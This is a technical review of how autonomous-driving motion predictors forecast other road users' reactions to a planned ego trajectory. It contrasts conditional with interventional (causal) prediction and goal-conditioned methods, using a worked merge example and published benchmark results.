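
The advantage over models without the ego vehicle's future as an input is also modest. Zhao and colleagues report an average error of 1.67 metres on NGSIM over horizons of 1 to 5 seconds, against 1.74 metres for the best competing model, which lacks this input. On HighD, the averages are 1.06 and 1.14 metres.

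*What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues, 2020) presents WIMP, a model that lets the planner change the scene instead of entering an ego trajectory. WIMP can forecast a car's motion on the assumption that it follows a particular lane, for example a left turn across the ego vehicle's path, even if that turn is unlikely. The planner can then concentrate on the futures that would affect it. It can also add or alter vehicles. When the researchers placed a stopped vehicle just beyond an intersection, WIMP no longer forecast a right turn into it. When they replaced a moving car in front with a stopped one, a typical forecast ended at 3.3 metres per second instead of 10.3. These responses are sensible, but they are illustrated examples, and no recordings of the altered scenes exist to check them against.

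Sun, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *M2I*, use conditioning to build a joint forecast of two road users. They call one the influencer and the other the reactor. The model forecasts the influencer as if the reactor did not exist, then forecasts the reactor given each of the influencer's possible trajectories:

p(influencer, reactor | C) ≈ p(influencer | C) · p(reactor | influencer, C)

An exact version of this formula holds in either order, so the approximation is the assumption that the influencer's forecast can ignore the reactor. For training, Sun and colleagues find where the two recorded paths come closest and label whichever agent gets there later as the reactor. Unlike the interactivity score, this rule gives a direction of influence, but it can be wrong. In the merges where the human slows early and the ego vehicle takes the opening, the ego vehicle reaches that point first, so the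 rule labels it the influencer even though it was reacting to the human.

M2I conditions on a forecast, which can be wrong, whereas a planner can condition on its own plan. *FJMP* (2022) extends the idea to chains of many vehicles and includes scenes in which the model correctly identifies which vehicle influences the other but mispredicts the influencer's trajectory. The error then carries over to the vehicle behind, which the model predicts will follow.

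### Plans that nobody drove

All the accuracy figures above come from tests in which the query was the trajectory the vehicle actually followed. But a planner comparing twenty candidates needs forecasts for at least nineteen trajectories it will not follow. The recording shows how others behaved alongside only one trajectory, so there is nothing to score the other forecasts against. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in models that generate driving video by using a simulator to rerun one scene with different ego actions. However, the other vehicles in the simulator follow a fixed script, so the test doesn't measure how well a model predicts reactions to the ego vehicle.

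Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't learn from a log exactly how people in that scene would have reacted to other plans, but they argue that it can learn from many scenes in which the ego vehicle did different things and apply this to new ones. Some of their examples support this. At an intersection without signals, the model forecast that the other vehicle would go first if the ego vehicle planned to stop, and would yield if it planned to proceed. In another scene, the model forecast that some vehicles would not react to the altered plans and would collide with the ego vehicle. Huang and colleagues attribute this to candidate plans that differ from the training data or from normal driving.

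They consider the failure tolerable because the planner will reject any plan that leads to a predicted collision. That makes the error safe, but it brings back the problem with unconditional forecasts, in which the planner rejects a manoeuvre because other road users appear unable to respond. It would be more dangerous if the model wrongly predicted that others would make room for an unusual plan, because the plan would look safe and the planner would not reject it.

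A predicted collision is also hard to interpret. When Song and colleagues gave their model an aggressive lane change, it predicted a crash. They took this as evidence that the model generalizes well, because the training recordings contain no crashes. Huang and colleagues interpreted a similar prediction as a failure to react. Either interpretation could be right for a given scene, depending on whether a real driver would have had time to brake, which can't be determined from the logs.

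Besides giving illustrated examples, Song and colleagues showed 25 people 20 pairs of videos. Each pair had one real recording and one version in which the ego vehicle followed a different plan and the model moved the surrounding cars. Asked which video looked unreasonable, the viewers picked the altered one 261 times out of 500 (52.2%), about what guessing would produce. So the forecasts generally looked plausible, but planning also requires predicting which of several plausible reactions, such as braking or holding speed, to expect.

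Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that, before relying on a conditional forecast, the planner check how probable the query is under the unconditional model and treat the forecast as unreliable if the query is unlikely. This check should catch plans unlike anything in the logs. If the logged drivers rarely tried assertive manoeuvres, it would also exclude many of those for which a planner most needs a conditional forecast.

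The check can also miss gaps in the data. In the merge, going first has an unconditional probability of 34%, so it would pass easily. But the human had kept speed in only 7 of the 34 merges where the ego driver went first, and those cases matter most to a planner that will go first regardless of what the human does.

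## Why does a conditional prediction differ from how others would react?

A conditional forecast for the ego vehicle going first is based on all 34 logged merges in which the ego driver went first. In 27 of them, the other driver had already slowed down. The forecast therefore applies to an ego vehicle that usually goes first because the other driver has let it in. A planner that will go first whether or not the other driver makes room needs a different forecast.

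*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) named that forecast interventional prediction. It estimates how other road users respond if the planner makes the ego vehicle follow a trajectory regardless of what those road users do. The idea comes from the theory of causality, which distinguishes seeing an action from carrying it out.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats that pick as if the expert had made it, it will predict the prize with certainty. The real chance is one half, because a random pick, unlike the expert's, is not evidence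 of where the prize is.

### Responses and choices

The same thing happens in traffic, and the formulas show where. Cut the future into short time steps. At each step, everyone moves in light of what everyone has done so far, so the probability of a whole future is a product of two kinds of term:

p(x, y | C) = Π_t r_t · c_t

r_t = p(y_t | x_<t, y_<t, C)

c_t = p(x_t | x_<t, y_<t, C)

Here x_<t and y_<t are the movements before step t. The r_t terms are the other road users' responses, and the c_t terms are the logged ego driver's choices. The product assumes that nobody reacts to a movement within the same step. Seff and colleagues defend this for half-second steps by arguing that an unimpaired driver generally needs at least that long to release the accelerator when the car in front brakes.

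A conditional forecast treats x as something observed, which means dividing the joint probability by p(x | C):

p(y | X = x, C) = Π_t r_t · Π_t c_t / p(x | C)

The conditional prediction still contains the choice terms. Each depends on what the other road users did earlier, so the product of these terms is large only for futures in which the logged driver would have been likely to follow x.

If the planner enforces x, the ego vehicle follows it regardless. The logged driver's choices no longer matter, and their terms drop out:

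p(y | do(X = x), C) = Π_t r_t

The "do" is standard notation for an action imposed from outside. The two forecasts differ by the factor Π_t c_t / p(x | C), which is how likely the logged driver was to follow x when the others did y, relative to how likely the driver was to follow x on average. The factor equals 1 if the driver would have followed x no matter what the others did. More generally, Zhang and colleagues state for driving world models that conditioning is equivalent to intervening only when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the history. Merging drivers check the traffic before they move, so their actions do carry such information.

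In the merge, the ego driver went first with probability 0.9 if the human had slowed and 0.1 if not, or 0.34 on average. Conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of early slowing by 0.9/0.34, or 2.65, and the probability of everything else by 0.1/0.34, or 0.29:

| What the human does | Ego vehicle observed going first | Ego vehicle made to go first |
|---|---|---|
| slows early | 0.270/0.34 = 79.4% | 30% |
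| keeps speed, then brakes in time | 0.042/0.34 = 12.4% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| keeps speed, does not brake in time | 0.028/0.34 = 8.2% | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% |

The unconditional forecast gave a 65.8% chance of a close pass, when the true chance was 28%. Conditioning on the plan lowers the estimate to 8.2%, which is too low. A planner that accepts a 10% risk of a close pass would therefore carry out the plan, and would have a close pass more than one time in four.

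The forecast for waiting is wrong too. Among logged merges in which the ego driver waited, the human had slowed early in only 4.5%, because the ego driver usually went when the human slowed. If the planner makes the ego vehicle wait, the human still slows early 30% of the time. So the conditional forecast makes going first look safer than it is and underestimates how often a gap will open if the ego vehicle waits.

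The first error grows when the drivers in the log are more careful. If they had gone first in only 1% of the cases where the human kept speed, the conditional forecast of danger would fall to 0.0028/0.277, or about 1%. The danger to a planner that goes regardless would still be 28%.

### Two cars and a collision point

Tang and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating a human-driven car and a robot car approaching the point where their paths cross. Both start 15 metres from the point, the human at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. At every moment, the car that would arrive sooner at its current speed has the right of way, so the human has it at the start. The car with the right of way drives on, and the other aims to stop at the point. The speeds follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers accelerate and brake, with random noise added. Each run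 lasts ten steps of 0.2 seconds.

The robot car's plan is to accelerate aggressively, at 5 metres per second squared, until it reaches 10 metres per second. To compute the conditional forecast, Tang and colleagues treated this trajectory as though a driver obeying the same model had produced it. They used likelihood weighting, which keeps the robot car on the planned trajectory, simulates the human, and weights each run by the probability that such a driver would have moved the robot car that way. Each weight is the product of the choice terms c_t. For the enforced forecast, they simply ran the plan and recorded what the human did. The histograms come from 10,000 trials.

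In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided, but when the robot car carried out the plan, the human sometimes did not yield and the cars could collide. Even when the human yielded, they started braking much later than in the forecast.

A rough calculation suggests why the braking comes so late. If the human holds 8 metres per second, it takes about 0.75 seconds before the robot car is due to reach the point first, and by then the human is 9 metres from it. Until then, the human has no reason to slow down. But a driver without the right of way would hardly ever accelerate as the robot car does, so likelihood weighting puts more weight on the runs in which random noise slowed the human early.

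The simulation shows that the error can be large enough for the prediction to miss every collision, but not how large the error usually is, because the driver model is artificial, few people would try the plan, and the published histograms cover only one starting position.

### Later motion in earlier forecasts

Recordings of real traffic contain no enforced plans to compare with, so Tang and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of the difference. In the enforced forecast, the response at step t depends only on ego movements before t, so what the ego vehicle does at second 5 can't affect the forecast for second 2. It can affect the conditional forecast for second 2, because the choice terms for second 5 depend on what the others did at second 2.

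*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) makes this a requirement, called causal consistency. Its planner divides the future into stages. If two ego plans are identical up to a given stage, the forecasts for other road users must also be identical up to that stage. The conditional forecast for the merge violates this requirement. The plans to go first and to wait are identical until the ego vehicle commits to one of them, but the forecast chance of early slowing is 79.4% for one plan and 4.5% for the other. It should be 30% for both.

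Chen and colleagues point out that a network violates the requirement if it encodes the ego trajectory as a whole. A network that predicts stage by stage satisfies it if it draws the same random numbers for both plans. The requirement doesn't cover the order of events within a stage, so later ego motion could still affect earlier reactions if the stages are long.

To measure the symptom, Tang and colleagues chose Trajectron++, a forecaster that accepts an ego plan, and the nuScenes dataset, with a horizon of 6 seconds. They cut the ego vehicle's recorded future into three segments of 2 seconds and calculated how much each segment improved the forecast of another road user's *first* 2 seconds. The calculation uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result fairly among its contributors. For segment i out of n,

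φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S) ]

where S runs over every subset of the other segments. The quantity ν(S) is the accuracy when the network receives the true segments in S and made-up ones for the rest. The made-up segments come from a version of Trajectron++ that forecasts the ego vehicle without a query. In effect, φ_i is the average benefit of revealing segment i, over all the combinations of other segments that the network might already have. Only the first segment should have any value.

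The plan reaches Trajectron++ in several ways. The part that generates the other road user's trajectory receives it one step at a time, which causes no trouble. During training, the plan also helps to infer a hidden code for the type of behaviour, but that step plays no role in prediction. The problem is that the network also summarizes the entire plan in advance and uses the summary to choose the hidden code when it predicts. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a second version with this summary masked out:

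| Ego segment revealed | Distance error, original | Distance error, masked | Likelihood, original | Likelihood, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0148 m | 0.0053 m | 0.0636 | 0.0119 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0049 m | 0.0000 m | 0.0192 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0044 m | 0.0000 m | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |

The entries are average improvements. Ego motion that had not yet happened accounted for 39% of the reduction in distance error in the original network, but essentially none of it when the summary was masked.

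These quantities are small, about 2 centimetres in total, and vary widely between cases. The standard deviation for the last segment is more than eight times its mean. Such variation would be expected if most recorded scenes contain little interaction, and Tang and colleagues argue that even road tests would reveal the bias only in the few scenes with much interaction. The mask also lowered the value of the first segment by almost two thirds, so it removed legitimate information about the near future along with the rest.

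### Why the less safe model can score better

Tang and colleagues also compared the two versions on ordinary accuracy. Without a plan, minADE was 1.73 metres, and both versions reduced it to 1.61. They differed on negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the recorded future more probability. The original network reduced it from 1.86 to 1.61, while the masked one reduced it only to 1.77. Nearly two thirds of the original network's gain in likelihood therefore depended on the faulty input, and a leaderboard using that measure would rank the faulty network first.

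Tang and colleagues conclude that a conditional model will always beat an interventional one if accuracy on recordings is the only measure. For example, an interventional model of the merge might forecast a 28% chance of danger when the ego vehicle goes first. In the log, the ego driver went first in 34 of every 100 merges, and 2.8 of those 34 were dangerous, or 8.2%. The interventional model seems to exaggerate the danger more than threefold, and it scores worse than a conditional model, which forecasts 8.2%. A test on logs always pairs a recorded ego trajectory with the traffic that the ego driver was watching at the time. Given those inputs, the conditional distribution is the best possible answer, however much data there is.

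In *MotionLM*, Seff and colleagues made the comparison on Waymo scenes with two interacting road users. They forecast one road user's motion in three ways: without the other's recorded future trajectory, with that trajectory revealed step by step, and with a modified model that saw all of it at once.

| What the model sees of the other road user's future | minADE | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
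| Nothing | 0.607 m | 0.141 | 0.3951 |
| Each step after it happens | 0.600 m | 0.138 | 0.4096 |
| The whole trajectory at once | 0.590 m | 0.134 | 0.4274 |

Soft mAP, a form of mean average precision, is higher when a model gives its highest probabilities to guesses within the miss tolerance. The score is averaged over eight kinds of movement, such as turning left or standing still. Whole-trajectory conditioning improved soft mAP more than twice as much as step-by-step conditioning did, and it also did better on every other measure.

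Seff and colleagues attribute the higher scores of whole-trajectory conditioning largely to forecasts that make no sense as reactions. In one scene, one car follows another, and the query has the rear car brake to a stop. With step-by-step conditioning, the front car continues at constant speed. With whole-trajectory conditioning, the front car also stops, as if the rear car had caused it to. When the query has the front car stop instead, both methods correctly forecast that the rear car will stop.

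They also describe a more dangerous case, in which an autonomous vehicle is stopped behind another car and evaluates a plan to drive forward into the space that car occupies. In logs, the rear car moves off after the front car does. The choice terms are therefore close to zero for every future in which the front car stays still, and a model conditioned on the whole plan predicts that the front car will move out of the way. The plan looks safe, but carrying it out would mean hitting a stationary car.

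Seff and colleagues support their explanation with selected scenes and don't measure how much of the extra accuracy comes from such forecasts. Part of that gain may be legitimate, because drivers anticipate one another.

New models still use whole-trajectory conditioning. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates driving video in which the surrounding vehicles are meant to respond to the ego vehicle. Part of its network takes the full sequence of ego actions and predicts each vehicle's positions over the whole horizon. It is trained on recorded ego actions and the trajectories that accompanied them. Its average error for other vehicles was 1.03 metres on Waymo data, compared with 1.14 for the best competing system, and 0.73 on nuPlan, compared with 0.98. Human judges preferred its reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons. But a model could also reduce its error on recordings by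 inferring from the ego plan that the other vehicles must have made room, and a car that makes room looks natural on video. The network also computes only one set of reactions for each plan, so for the merge it could predict that the human yields but could not give the probability of the close pass.

### Overwriting the ego vehicle's moves

Step-by-step models offer a simple way to enforce a plan. *MotionLM* represents each half-second of movement as one of 169 tokens, much as a language model represents text. To generate a joint future, it draws a token for every road user and adds the tokens to the history, and it does this 16 times to cover 8 seconds. To enforce a plan, the software converts it into tokens and, after each step, replaces the token drawn for the ego vehicle with the planned one. The model then draws the other road users' next tokens from a history in which the ego vehicle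 has followed the plan so far, with no access to the rest of the plan.

Overwriting removes exactly the terms c_t, as enforcement should. Each c_t is the probability the model assigned to the ego token from the plan. The software never uses this probability, so each rollout is a sample from the product of the responses r_t alone.

In 1,000 rollouts of the merge with the ego vehicle forced to go first, the human would slow early in about 300, brake in time in 420 and fail to brake in time in 280. To turn these counts into a conditional forecast, the software would have to weight the 300 rollouts by 0.9 and the other 700 by 0.1. The weighted counts would be 270, 42 and 28, so the probability that the human fails to brake in time would be 28/340, or 8.2%.

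*INTERACT* obtains its forecasts by overwriting, which it describes as "exact conditioning" on the plan. The phrase is misleading because overwriting enforces the plan exactly inside the model but leaves out the weights that conditioning includes in probability theory. As a result, the forecast can differ by a factor of three from the output of a network trained to predict p(Y | X = x, C), even if both networks are perfect.

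According to Tang and colleagues, several earlier forecasters overwrote the ego vehicle's actions because exact conditioning on a joint model is intractable. Over 16 steps, the weights become tiny for nearly every rollout, so very few rollouts would count. The designers of these forecasters regarded overwriting as an approximation to the conditional distribution, but for a planner, overwriting was closer to the right answer than the conditional distribution itself.

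### Causes that the log does not record

Overwriting keeps later ego motion from affecting earlier reactions, but it can't remove a hidden common cause, which is something that influenced both the ego driver and the other road user but is missing from the model's input.

Now suppose that a human who intends to make room in the merge waves first, and that the log doesn't record the wave. The ego driver sees it and pulls out at once, so in the log the ego vehicle now moves before the human slows. All the probabilities stay the same. In 27 of the 34 merges where the ego vehicle pulls out, the human has waved and is about to slow down. A step-by-step model can't take the wave into account, so it will learn that humans usually slow down once the ego vehicle pulls out. It will forecast a danger of 8.2%, even though it respects the order of events. For a planner that pulls out regardless of any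 wave, the danger is still 28%.

A step-by-step model can make the same mistake in Tolstaya and colleagues' example, where two cars slow down side by side at a traffic light. Suppose the light changes after the moment of prediction and the ego driver brakes first. A model that doesn't simulate the light may learn that cars in the next lane slow down when the ego vehicle does. If a planner then makes the ego vehicle brake at a green light, the model will predict that the car beside it brakes too.

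Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on an action and enforcing it give the same prediction once the model observes the common cause. They add that observations often contain enough information to reveal that cause indirectly, which reduces the error. In the merge, recording the wave would be enough. A model that uses camera images might detect a wave or a driver's glance that a list of positions leaves out. But nobody can tell from the log alone whether every common cause has been recorded. Seff and colleagues accordingly say that their step-by-step forecasts approximate causal intervention when there are no such hidden causes.

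Even with every cause recorded, the enforced forecast needs more data than the conditional one. In the merge, it depends crucially on how often the human brakes in time after keeping speed, and only 7 of every 100 logged merges show this. Yet the enforced forecast gives those cases a weight of 70%. With 1,000 logged merges, the estimate of a 28% danger would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and with 100 merges about 13. If the logged drivers had never gone first in that situation, the network's estimate would be a guess. For this reason, Tang and colleagues call their test of temporal order only a basic requirement, and also want planners to detect plans unlike those in the training data.

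Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that any claim about how the world would respond to an action nobody took should rest on explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by interactive simulation, controlled experiments or natural experiments. A controlled experiment on public roads would be too dangerous because it would mean merging at random moments without regard to the other driver.

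Researchers can run that experiment in a simulator. Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026), in *BranchDrive*, recorded 606 driving situations in the CARLA simulator, each with 13 futures. In one, an expert program drives as usual. In the other 12, the software forces the ego vehicle to accelerate, brake, or steer left or right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds, then returns control to the expert. The model receives the same history for all 13, so it can't infer from that history which action comes next. Khanzada and colleagues do not claim to measure exact causal effects, because they replay each route from the beginning and can't guarantee that the simulator reaches an identical state every time. The larger limitation for the merge is that the other drivers are also simulated, and people may react differently to a forced manoeuvre.

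*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from real scenes and imposes an ego trajectory that differs from the recorded one. If the other vehicles simply replay the log, at least one collides with the ego vehicle in 83% of the 2,636 nuPlan scenarios. The benchmark checks whether simulated vehicles avoid collisions they would be to blame for, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways. These checks test reactions to an imposed plan, which measuring closeness to the log does not. But they measure whether the reactions are good driving, and no recording shows how often a real driver would have reacted that well. A model in which everyone brakes in time would therefore do better on the collision measures than one that reproduced a real 28% failure rate.

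### Foresight that real drivers have

People often have a good idea of what the ego vehicle will do next, although the case against whole-trajectory conditioning assumes they don't. When a car signals, drifts toward the lane marking or matches its speed to a gap, the driver behind can make room before the merge begins. A log that records only positions might show the driver making room at second 3 and the car merging at second 5, so the driver appears to respond to a merge that hasn't happened yet.

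Suppose ego drivers signal half the time, and the human slows early with probability 0.5 after a signal and 0.1 without one. The average is still 0.3, so a step-by-step model without access to indicators still forecasts a 28% danger for any plan to go first. The actual danger is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% for a planner that signals and 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% for one that doesn't. For the signalled merge, the step-by-step forecast is too high, but it is closer than the conditional forecast of 8.2%.

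A Shapley value above zero for later ego motion may therefore partly reflect a signal that the other driver saw and the model didn't, rather than error alone. The same is true of the extra accuracy in the *MotionLM* experiment. Neither test can separate this legitimate foresight from the kind that leads the model to predict the front car will stop for the car behind.

Adding the signal to the ego vehicle's sequence of moves would resolve this case without giving the model future information, because the indicator comes on at second 1 and the human responds at second 3. The trajectory already includes early motion, although a coarse representation can blur it. *MotionLM* rounds each half-second displacement to steps of roughly 0.3 metres, so a slow drift toward the next lane may register late. Indicators are harder to include in existing models. The network that Tolstaya and colleagues built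 takes past turn signals as input, but its query consists only of future positions, so a planner cannot include two seconds of signalling before a merge in the plan it submits.

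## How does prediction from a goal position work, and what does it leave open?

A planner needs forecasts to work out the full trajectory that conditional prediction takes as input, but it knows its destination from the start. Goal-conditioned prediction uses that destination and leaves the path to the model. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (Steiner, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists knowledge of the ego vehicle's destination as one of the two main differences between planning and prediction, since a predictor doesn't know where anyone is going. *PlanTRansformer* (2026) starts from the same difference.

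### Guessed goals and given goals

Researchers also use "goal-based" and "goal-conditioned" for predictors that receive no goal. One example is *DenseTNT*, by Gu, Sun and Zhao, a modified version of which won Waymo's 2021 motion prediction challenge. DenseTNT places candidate endpoints a metre apart on the lanes within 50 metres of a vehicle and gives each one a probability. It then selects a small set of endpoints and computes a trajectory to each. Gu and colleagues start with the endpoint because most of the uncertainty about a trajectory lies there.

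Sun, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Driven Pseudo Labels for Interpretable Goal-Conditioned Interactive Trajectory Prediction*, describe such models with a formula that amounts to

p(y | C) = Σ_g p(g | C) · p(y | g, C)

where y is the future of one road user and g is its endpoint. The sum covers every candidate endpoint, so the result is an unconditional forecast. The model guesses the goal as an intermediate step.

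In this task, the planner supplies g for the ego vehicle, so the model does not need p(g | C) for that vehicle. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier model that receives road users' destinations as addressing "a different task" from their own. The other road users' endpoints remain unknown. Separate guesses about them can conflict, just as marginal forecasts can, so Sun and colleagues assign probabilities to pairs of endpoints. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of road users, they first discard each car's least likely endpoints.

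### How PRECOG works

PRECOG, the forecaster from Rhinehart and colleagues, takes a goal for the ego vehicle. Underneath is a model that moves every vehicle forward one step at a time:

s_t = m_t + σ_t · z_t

Here s_t is a vehicle's position at step t. The mean m_t is where the vehicle would be if it kept its velocity, plus a correction computed by a neural network. The network also computes σ_t, which sets how widely the position varies around the mean. Both depend on the scene and on what all the vehicles did before step t, so vehicles react to one another with a delay of one step. z_t is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, separately for each vehicle at each step.

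Rhinehart and colleagues treat these draws as the drivers' decisions. Two drivers in the same situation have the same m_t and σ_t, but one may brake while the other keeps going because their draws z_t differ. Since each vehicle has its own draws, the software can fix the ego vehicle's decisions and leave the other vehicles' random. The ego vehicle then influences the others only through its past positions.

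To forecast from a goal g, the software searches for ego decisions that lead there:

1. It picks starting values for the ego vehicle's draws.
2. It samples 12 sets of draws for the other vehicles and computes the 12 joint futures.
3. It scores the ego draws and adjusts them to raise the score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, with new draws for the others each time, until ten adjustments in a row bring no improvement.
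5. It keeps the best ego draws, samples the others once more, and returns the resulting futures as the forecast.

The score is the average, over the sampled futures, of

log q(x, y | C) + log N(g; x_T, 0.1)

The first term is the log-probability of the joint future under the model. It is higher when the ego vehicle moves as logged drivers usually did, and when the model predicts a narrower range of next positions for everyone. Rhinehart and colleagues include the other vehicles in this term because a plan judged only by the ego vehicle's own trajectory might put other drivers at risk. The second term rewards ending near the goal. With a variance of 0.1 square metres, ending one metre away lowers the score by 5, the same as if the future were about 150 times less probable.

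The search fixes the ego vehicle's decisions, but the vehicle's path can still change because its mean m_t depends on the other drivers. If a sampled driver brakes in front of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle's path changes too.

The result differs from the exact distribution p(X, Y | X_T = g, C), which would also give more weight to decisions by the others that make the goal easier to reach. Suppose the ego vehicle in the merge can reach its goal only by going first. Exact conditioning would then give the conditional forecast, in which the human slows early 79.4% of the time. PRECOG samples the human's decisions without regard to the goal, so with a perfect model the figure would be 30%, as in the interventional forecast. The search also returns only one set of ego decisions, so if there are two good ways to reach the goal, the forecast covers only one of them.

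### What the ego vehicle's goal adds to accuracy

Rhinehart and colleagues tested PRECOG on nuScenes recordings and on traffic from the CARLA simulator. Each forecast covers 20 steps, which is 4 seconds in nuScenes and, in the main account of the experiment, 2 seconds in CARLA. The goal was the ego vehicle's recorded final position. Each error below is the mean squared distance, in square metres, between the recording and the closest of 12 predicted joint futures. In scenes with five vehicles, the error for the vehicles other than the ego vehicle is an average over all four.

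| Scenes | Ego vehicle, no goal | Ego vehicle, with goal | Others, no goal | Others, with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2 vehicles | 0.196 | 0.055 | 0.478 | 0.426 |
| CARLA, 5 vehicles | 0.340 | 0.066 | 0.812 | 0.784 |
| nuScenes, 2 vehicles | 0.955 | 0.158 | 1.233 | 0.871 |
| nuScenes, 5 vehicles | 1.861 | 0.149 | 3.186 | 3.097 |

The ego vehicle's error fell by 72 to 92%, as expected when the model is given that vehicle's endpoint. The other vehicles' error fell much less, by 29% and 11% in the two-vehicle scenes and by about 3% in the five-vehicle scenes. In the five-vehicle nuScenes scenes, the ego vehicle accounts for 83% of the total improvement, and the improvement for each of the other cars is smaller than the standard error of its score. Still, providing the goal reduced the other vehicles' error in all 20 comparisons across scenes with two to five vehicles, so the effect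 is probably not due to chance.

Part of the gain for the other vehicles may come from how error is measured. The software picks the joint future that is best across all vehicles, then computes each vehicle's error from it. Without the goal, a future that is right about the other car may not be picked because it is wrong about the ego vehicle. When the goal is given, every future is nearly right about the ego vehicle, so the choice depends mostly on the others. Their error could therefore fall even if their forecasts had not changed. This effect should be strongest with only two vehicles, which is also where the gains were largest.

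Giving a forecaster the ego vehicle's goal does not guarantee better forecasts for other vehicles. Rhinehart and colleagues also gave the goal to DESIRE, an older forecaster, by training a small network to choose the ego vehicle's hidden variables. In nuScenes scenes with two vehicles, the ego vehicle's error fell from 3.00 to 0.46, but the other vehicle's error rose from 3.61 to 8.60.

### From a timed position to a route

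PRECOG's goal is a position at a fixed time. Other systems use goals that fix less:

| Goal | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position at a fixed time | the endpoint and, roughly, the average speed | the path and the speed profile |
| Position without a time | the place | also when the ego vehicle gets there |
| Target lane | the lane | also how far along it the ego vehicle gets |
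| Route | the roads to follow and the turns to make | also the choice between parallel lanes |

A navigation system can supply a route or a distant destination, but not the ego vehicle's exact position 8 seconds from now, because that depends on traffic. In tests, that position usually comes from the recording, so it can reveal how an interaction ended. A target lane specifies less about the future, and Khandelwal and colleagues used one to guide forecasts of other cars.

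*Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018) developed the same kind of search for a single vehicle before PRECOG and used it to drive in CARLA. In one version, the 4-second plan had to end at one of several waypoints along the route or at the car's current position. This limited where the plan could end but didn't fix how soon the car would reach each waypoint. The planner tended to choose nearer waypoints when something blocked the road and farther ones when it was clear.

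They then loosened the goal from points to the lines between them, and to a strip around those lines. In traffic, the model reached its destination without a collision in 84% of runs with points and 88% with either lines or strips in a town it had not seen in training. In the training town, the success rates were 92% with points and 84% with either lines or strips. The looser goals thus had little effect on success, but red-light violations increased from 35% with points to 54% with strips in the new town, and from 26% to 56% in the training town.

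The 2018 planner also worked with bad goals. When all the waypoints lay on the wrong side of the road, it still completed all ten runs in the training town and seven of ten in the new one, and it spent at most 3.2% of its time in the wrong lane. For this test, the researchers reduced the weight of the goal so that driving patterns learned from logged data could override it. This helps when the route is wrong, but those patterns can also override a correct goal.

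### Getting a model to follow its route

In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) found this problem with an even coarser goal, a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They tested Hydra-MDP, a planner that picks from thousands of candidate trajectories, at 1,512 intersections and gave it every feasible command at each one. It failed to follow more than 30% of the commands. Logs pair each scene with only the command that the driver carried out, so a network can learn to infer the turn from the scene without using the command.

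Adding scenes with alternative commands to the training data raised compliance from 69.6% to 74.8% for Hydra-MDP, and from 73.9% to 87.6% for Wu and colleagues' own planner. Nobody had driven the alternative turns, so where training needed an example to imitate, Wu and colleagues used the candidate trajectory with the best combined score for safety, progress, comfort and compliance. Their planner's driving score, which doesn't count compliance, fell from 91.4 to 88.0.

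*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell, 2023) restricts an existing predictor, PGP, to paths on the route. PGP represents the road as a graph in which each node is a short piece of lane and each edge leads to the next piece or to a neighbouring lane. It gives every edge a probability, samples many walks through the graph, and turns each walk into a trajectory with its own speed profile. The new version, GC-PGP, needs no retraining. It sets the probability of every edge off the route to zero, and the vehicle then follows the most probable trajectory.

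They compared this with other ways of using the route in 323 intersection scenes from nuPlan. The error is the average distance between the planned and recorded trajectories over 8 seconds. Progress is the share of the recorded path that the ego vehicle covered in closed-loop simulation.

| Use of the route | Error | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (PGP) | 2.48 m | 0.36 |
| Bonus for edges on the route | 2.41 m | 0.30 |
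| Label on each piece of lane | 2.15 m | 0.37 |
| Off-route edges removed, in training too | 2.20 m | 0.43 |
| Off-route trajectories discarded afterwards | 1.98 m | 0.43 |
| Off-route edges removed after training (GC-PGP) | 1.80 m | 0.47 |

GC-PGP had the lowest error, 27% below PGP's. It also made the most progress, but that lead is less certain because progress varied by about 0.08 between training runs. The version with labels could still produce plans that didn't follow the route, and in one left turn its plans alternated between turning and going straight.

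Even GC-PGP covered less than half of the recorded path, while a simple rule-based planner covered 81%. Hallgarten and colleagues found that, on average, GC-PGP got far enough to clear the intersection but then drove too slowly along the next lane. The route determined where to turn but not how fast to drive. Its plans remained unsteady for the same reason, with the endpoint moving an average of 2.80 metres from one plan to the next, compared with 3.65 metres for PGP.

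GC-PGP applies the route only to the ego vehicle's plan. Steiner and colleagues gave the route to SceneMotion, a model that produces six joint futures for up to eight road users, so the route could also affect the forecasts for others. In their best version, the model received the ego vehicle's final destination, which lay beyond the 8-second horizon, and a label on each lane of the route. On nuPlan data, minADE for the ego vehicle fell by 10%, from 0.344 to 0.311 metres. For all road users together, it fell by only 2%, from 0.435 to 0.426 metres, and the ego vehicle's improvement may explain part of that. The rate of overlaps between predicted vehicles stayed at about 27%.

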